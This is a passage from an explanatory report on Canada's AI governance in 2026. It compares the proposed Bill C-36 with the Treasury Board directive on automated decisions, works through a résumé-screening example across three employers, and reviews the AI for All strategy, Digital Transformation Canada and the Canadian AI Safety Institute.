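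The government argues that the bill gives people more control over their information and organizations clearer rules for responsible innovation, according to Canadian Government Executive's *Ottawa moves to modernize privacy rules for the AI era*. Solomon has also presented privacy as a foundation for public trust in AI. These arguments support updating the law, but they don't explain why the Privacy Commissioner couldn't enforce it.

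Bill C-36 has moved slowly. In late August it was awaiting second-reading debate, according to the official record, Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026). It was still pending in mid-September, when Rijo wrote in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (2026) that the fall session would decide its fate. Even if passed, it couldn't have taken full effect by December, because it depends on the commission in Bill C-34. Geist expects it to take effect around 2030, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026).

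### How Bill C-36 compares with the directive

Both sets of rules cover software that only advises a human. They differ in when they apply and in what happens to an organization that ignores them.

| | The directive (federal departments) | Bill C-36 (private sector, not in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Plain-language notice from Level II up | General disclosure that the organization uses automated systems |
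| Explanation | General at Level I; individual for certain decisions at higher levels | Individual right if the effect is legal or similarly significant |
| Human review | A human makes the final decision at Levels III and IV | A person can write to an employee able to review the result |
| Prior assessment | Published Algorithmic Impact Assessment for every covered system | Privacy impact assessment in certain cases |
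| Enforcement | Internal measures by the Treasury Board; court review of the decision | Orders, penalties and, after a finding of a breach, lawsuits |

The directive requires more than Bill C-36 would before a system is launched. A department has to rate its system, test it for bias and publish the assessment. Under the bill, an organization would need a privacy impact assessment before sending personal information abroad, or before using it without consent on the basis of a "legitimate interest". Using software to refuse people loans would not in itself require an assessment.

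Bill C-36 provides for stronger enforcement than the directive. It would allow an outside body to investigate and fine a company, whereas the Treasury Board is part of the government it oversees. The bill's human review is weaker than the directive's at the top two impact levels, because a company could let software refuse people and review the decision only if they object. Many people will never object, especially if they don't realize that software was involved.

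Passing the bill would not change the rules for federal departments. The directive and the Privacy Act, the 1983 privacy law for the federal public sector, would still govern their use of AI. The act requires institutions to take reasonable steps to use accurate information in decisions about people, but it has no specific rules on automated decisions. The Privacy Commissioner can investigate complaints under the act but generally can't order an institution to change a decision. The government consulted the public on modernizing the act in 2020 and 2021, and the review continues.

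### One résumé tool, three employers

Suppose that in 2026 a federal department, a bank and a furniture chain in Ontario all buy the same tool, which scores résumés and rejects the lowest-scoring half before anyone reads them.

The department has to assess the tool and test it for bias before using it. It could let the tool reject applicants automatically at Level II, with notice to them, but not at Level III. The duty to explain individual decisions is less certain here, because it covers regulatory actions and refusals of a benefit or service, and rejecting a job applicant may be neither.

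A bank can use an AI tool to screen job applicants without following the steps in the Treasury Board directive. PIPEDA protects the applicants' personal information because banks are federally regulated. The Canadian Human Rights Act bans discriminatory hiring, but a rejected applicant would have trouble proving discrimination without knowing how the tool works. From May 2027, the banking supervisor's guideline on model risk will cover banks' AI models, though its main purpose is to keep banks sound rather than to protect job applicants.

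Bill C-36 would help the bank's applicants more. Hicks Morley's *Canada Tables Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026) describes the bill's scope as similar to PIPEDA's, which includes job applicants at federally regulated businesses. An automatic rejection would probably count as a "similarly significant" effect, since the GDPR's preamble cites automated recruiting as an example. The applicant could then ask for an explanation and write to someone at the bank. However, the bank would not have to complete a bias test like the directive's.

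The furniture chain is provincially regulated, so PIPEDA doesn't cover its handling of job applicants' information, and Bill C-36 probably wouldn't change that. Since January 2026, Ontario has required employers with at least 25 employees to state in public job postings if they use AI to screen applicants. The chain must follow that rule and the province's human rights code, but it doesn't have to explain how the tool scored anyone.

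AIDA would have made the biggest difference to these applicants. The 2023 amendments classed hiring software as a high-impact system, so a vendor selling it across provincial borders would have had to assess and reduce the risk of bias before putting it on the market. The furniture chain's applicants would have benefited even though federal privacy law did not cover the chain.

The rules also depend on where the chain is hiring. If it used the tool to hire for a store in Montreal, Quebec's privacy law would require it to tell applicants when a decision about them is fully automated. If an applicant asked, the chain would also have to give the main reasons for the decision and let the applicant put their case to a member of staff.

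## What do the national strategies and the AI Safety Institute add?

Canada's AI strategies wouldn't give those job applicants any new rights. They set out what the government wants to fund and how it hopes people will use AI, and a company can ignore them without breaking the law. The Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), a federal research body launched in November 2024, has no power over employers either. But the strategies affect how much AI federal departments buy and how quickly, and so how many systems the directive covers.

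### Which strategy is which

The government has three AI strategies with similar names:

| | Pan-Canadian AI Strategy | AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025–2027 | AI for All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2017, renewed in 2022 | March 2025 | June 2026 |
| Owner | ISED | TBS | ISED and the AI minister |
| Main aim | Research, talent and commercial use | AI in federal departments | AI across the economy and public services |
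| Budget | $125 million, then about $443 million | No separate budget apparent | Many separate amounts, no total |
| Binding force | Only on organizations that accept funding | None of its own | None |

The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy mostly funds researchers. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) oversees it, and the research organization CIFAR runs the talent and research programs, according to ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0*. The strategy also funds three national AI institutes (Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto), industry groups called Global Innovation Clusters, and the Standards Council of Canada. ISED sets conditions through contribution agreements, which bind only the organizations that receive funding.

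The public service strategy, which TBS wrote for departments, prioritizes a centre of expertise on AI, secure and responsible use, staff training, and openness about what departments are doing. The Government of Canada's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in government* (2026), a TBS web page, links to a public tracker of the strategy's actions, the AI Register, and guidance on the AIA. A department that falls behind on the strategy hasn't broken a Treasury Board rule, but it still has to follow the directive.

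Departments had very different starting points. In GovInsider's *Canada tackles legacy while advancing a whole-of-government AI strategy*, Dominic Rochon, a senior federal technology official, compared the strategy to "1,000 flowers blooming" at different speeds. He said public servants have few shared AI tools because departments have long designed and paid for their own systems.

AI for All is much broader than the other two. Prime Minister Mark Carney announced it on June 4, 2026, after a consultation that drew more than 11,000 submissions. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, sets a target of raising the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. The government also wants Canada to depend less on foreign computing companies. The largest amounts include $700 million to give smaller firms affordable computing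 power and $500 million for regional programs that help businesses adopt AI. Some of the money comes from earlier budgets, so adding up all the figures would be misleading.

AI for All also builds on the Pan-Canadian strategy. For example, it would increase the number of research chairs CIFAR funds from 130 to nearly 200 and give the three institutes $130 million to help turn research into companies.

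### What AI for All promises about government's own AI

The government says in AI for All that it will "lead by example" in using AI responsibly. It plans to buy AI faster through an Office of Digital Transformation, recruit technical experts for departments, and make sure federal AI systems work equally well in English and French. It also wants to be a "strategic anchor customer" for Canadian AI companies, meaning an early and reliable buyer whose business helps them win customers abroad.

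The main safeguard is a "human-in-the-loop" approach to "meaningful decisions and tasks". The government doesn't define a meaningful decision. The promise is stricter than the directive if the term includes every refusal of a benefit, but it adds little if the term includes only the decisions at Levels III and IV. The government also doesn't explain what the human has to do, so an official could approve 200 recommendations in an afternoon, probably without checking much, and still be in the loop.

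AI for All doesn't mention the Treasury Board, the directive, the AIA or the AI Register. It promises "high standards for transparency, privacy, and accountability" without naming the rules that already set some of those standards. The omission has no legal effect, because a strategy from ISED can't suspend a Treasury Board directive, and it may reflect who wrote the document and for whom. But a company that relied on the strategy to learn about selling AI to the government wouldn't find out that its product might need a published assessment, a bias test and an outside review.

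The omission is more awkward because the government would have several interests in the same companies. AI for All includes a $500 million fund that could buy shares in promising Canadian AI firms. A department might have to publish an unflattering assessment of a product from a company that the government partly owns and is promoting to foreign buyers. The directive would still require the assessment, but the department rates its own project and would be under more pressure to rate it generously.

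### The Office of Digital Transformation

The Liberals proposed the office during the spring 2025 election, and the government committed to it in that November's budget. It now exists as Digital Transformation Canada, under the procurement minister, so it's outside both ISED and TBS.

The agency's chief executive is Patrick Pichette, a former chief financial officer of Google. Before his appointment, he served on the task force that advised the AI minister, Evan Solomon, on the new strategy. Hemmadi reported that Pichette's submission proposed letting an AI-focused department make purchasing decisions faster and with less paperwork. Pichette also wanted the government to make Cohere its national champion and give it large contracts. He had led investments in Cohere as a partner at the venture capital firm Inovia. If the agency bought from Cohere while he still had a stake in it, that would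 raise a conflict-of-interest question.

So far the government's purchases from Cohere and other startups, such as the customer-service company Ada, have been small pilots and tests, but that could change quickly. Pringle (2026) reported in *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* that the November 2026 budget set aside $1 billion over five years for a Government Transformation Fund to speed up technology projects. The budget also pays for short-term fellowships for outside experts, who Prime Minister Carney's office says will help public servants learn to evaluate technology as well as buy it.

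The agency can change how departments get AI, but TBS's rules still apply when departments use it. If the agency buys one summarizing tool for ten departments, those that use it on benefit claims need an AIA, while those that use it only on news articles don't. The agency therefore can't complete one assessment that covers all ten.

Bulk buying also makes the contract more important, because the agency's negotiators would have to secure the directive's testing rights before they know how every department will use the product. If they forgot, each department would have to ask the supplier for access after the government had already paid.

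TBS also helps promote purchases from Canadian firms, while its Responsible Data and AI team writes the rules for assessing what they sell. The government's 2025 budget gave TBS and the procurement department $105.9 million to carry out the Buy Canadian policy, according to The Logic, a business news outlet.

### What the AI Safety Institute does

François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, launched CAISI in Montreal on November 12, 2024. The government had set aside $50 million for AI safety that April, according to Brooks's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (CIFAR, 2024). ISED leads the institute but relies on two other organizations for much of the research. CIFAR funds projects that independent researchers propose. The National Research Council (NRC), the government's own research organization, runs projects on federal priorities such as cybersecurity,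 according to Law360's *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*.

The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing that prepares a minister for questions in Parliament, reports that the NRC side had started 13 projects. Their subjects include deepfake detection, safe robots and the risks of AI agents that act on their own. Some also develop benchmarks and evaluations for AI models. In November 2025 the institute launched two longer research projects, one on synthetic content in the justice system and the other on AI models that handle some dialects worse than others.

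The public record is much clearer about CAISI's research topics than about which commercial models it has tested or what it found. When the institute launched, The Logic reported that its mandate included testing, but that officials hadn't decided which risks to check for or whether to seek access to models before their release. The OECD lists technical evaluation of advanced models as one of the institute's main activities, along with developing test methods and working with other countries.

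Cooperating with the UK could help Canada, since the UK has more experience in testing. On October 13, 2026, the two governments renewed their 2024 partnership. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), their institutes will regularly share information on the abilities and risks of the most advanced models. They are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

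In AI for All, the government promised another $50 million for CAISI to track new risks, do technical research and carry out "transparent evaluations" of models. That would double the original funding, though it's a fourteenth of what the strategy offers smaller firms for computing power. Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* describes CAISI's role as funding research and informing policy, without regulatory authority, and the new money would not change that. CAISI can publish a worrying result, but it can't force a developer to fix the model or a department to stop using it.

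No source shows that CAISI tests the systems departments buy, or that it has a formal link to TBS or the AIA. The closest thing to a link is a general aim, stated in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, to provide tools that help the federal government prepare for advanced AI. A department could choose to have an NRC researcher review its system, because the directive accepts experts from other government bodies, but the researcher would be acting as an ordinary peer reviewer.

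The two kinds of testing also assess different things. A CAISI evaluation might find invented details in 2% of a language model's summaries. An AIA should cover what happens when one of those summaries concerns a disability claim, and whether the officer has time to compare it with the file. A department would learn more from both, because it can't determine from the model's error rate alone how many people would lose benefits.

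### Buying quickly or assessing first

Slow adoption has drawbacks. People wait months for permits and benefits, and software that clears routine cases could give officers more time for difficult ones. The government plans to cut the public service by 10% by 2029, so departments will have fewer people to do the work. Hemmadi noted that Canadian startups have complained for years that federal procurement is too onerous and favours large multinationals. If buying a tool takes two years, it may be obsolete when the department gets it, and only one company may have had enough money to wait for the sale.

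The government's best example in AI for All is CHARTWatch, a system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto that monitors patients' data and warns staff hours before someone is likely to deteriorate. A study in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* found that unexpected deaths on the ward fell by 26% after the hospital turned it on. Delaying a tool like that over paperwork would be hard to justify.

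But CHARTWatch is also a good argument for assessment. Researchers measured the results and found that it helped. The system warns nurses and doctors, who decide what to do. Many government tools are harder to check. If a system wrongly marks an application as weak, the applicant may give up, and the department will never find out about the mistake. A faulty tool can also affect thousands of files before anyone notices, far more than one careless officer would.

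A department has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. Once staff depend on a product, it becomes expensive to demand better documentation or switch suppliers. Job cuts make this worse, because they could leave too few officials for the government to rely on human review of the software's work.

In AI for All, the government cites a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI. It argues that trust is "not a brake on innovation" but what makes wide adoption possible. By that reasoning, published assessments should help its plans, at least when the results are good.

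The two goals conflict less than they appear to in the debate. The startups' complaint is about bidding for federal work, and the government could simplify the bidding without weakening the AIA. For example, TBS's page already links to a list of qualified AI suppliers, which could save companies from proving their credentials each time. The directive also has fewer requirements for low-risk systems. And since departments seem to have published so few AIAs, the questionnaire probably isn't the main thing slowing them down. The case for assessing a system before using it seems stronger when the system can refuse someone a benefit or a visa, because the applicant suffers most of the harm from a mistake.

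### Missing deadlines and the first results

Ha's news report on the launch of AI for All criticized the strategy's lack of safety details. Most of the strategy's dates are for economic goals: a supercomputer and up to 250,000 new jobs by 2031, and the business adoption target by 2034. The government set no deadline for expanding CAISI, starting a planned certification program for trustworthy AI products, or putting the human-in-the-loop promise into practice. It also named no penalty for a department that breaks that promise. For companies, enforcement would have to come from separate laws, including the two bills now before Parliament.

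Solomon defended the plan in its foreword as "exactly the pragmatic and prudent approach Canadians told us they wanted". On timing, the government says elsewhere in the document that AI moves too fast for a fixed plan and that it will keep reviewing this one. That's a fair reason not to write detailed technical rules into a strategy, but a weaker one for setting no date by which CAISI must publish its first evaluations under the new funding, since a deadline can also be revised.

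In September 2026, Solomon told reporters that Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" on AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*). Carney had just signed an international call for control of the most advanced models. In November, the government joined another declaration with other countries and developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). These commitments may help Canada influence rules abroad, but they don't address the complaint about deadlines and enforcement at home.

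By early December 2026, six months after the launch, the government had made more visible progress on training and adoption than on safeguards:

- **Training:** Solomon launched a $13 million literacy program in September. Friesen (2026), in *Ottawa puts $13 million into AI literacy*, reported that its free courses would target up to one million post-secondary students and more than 50,000 school educators. The strategy had promised to reach only about 3,000 educators.
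- **Business adoption:** In October the government expanded its regional AI support in the Prairies, where it will help companies in five sectors, according to Kervin (2026), in *Ottawa expands AI support across the Prairies*.
- **Government purchasing:** Digital Transformation Canada is operating, and the budget includes its $1 billion fund. Osborne (2026), in *Did the budget forget the internet… again?*, welcomed the idea but pointed out that the government hadn't explained which projects the money would pay for.
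- **Laws:** The government introduced the privacy and online safety bills within two weeks of the launch, but Parliament has passed neither, and the Privacy Act review continues.
- **Safety testing:** CAISI has its renewed partnership with the UK, but the two countries have not yet committed to joint evaluations.
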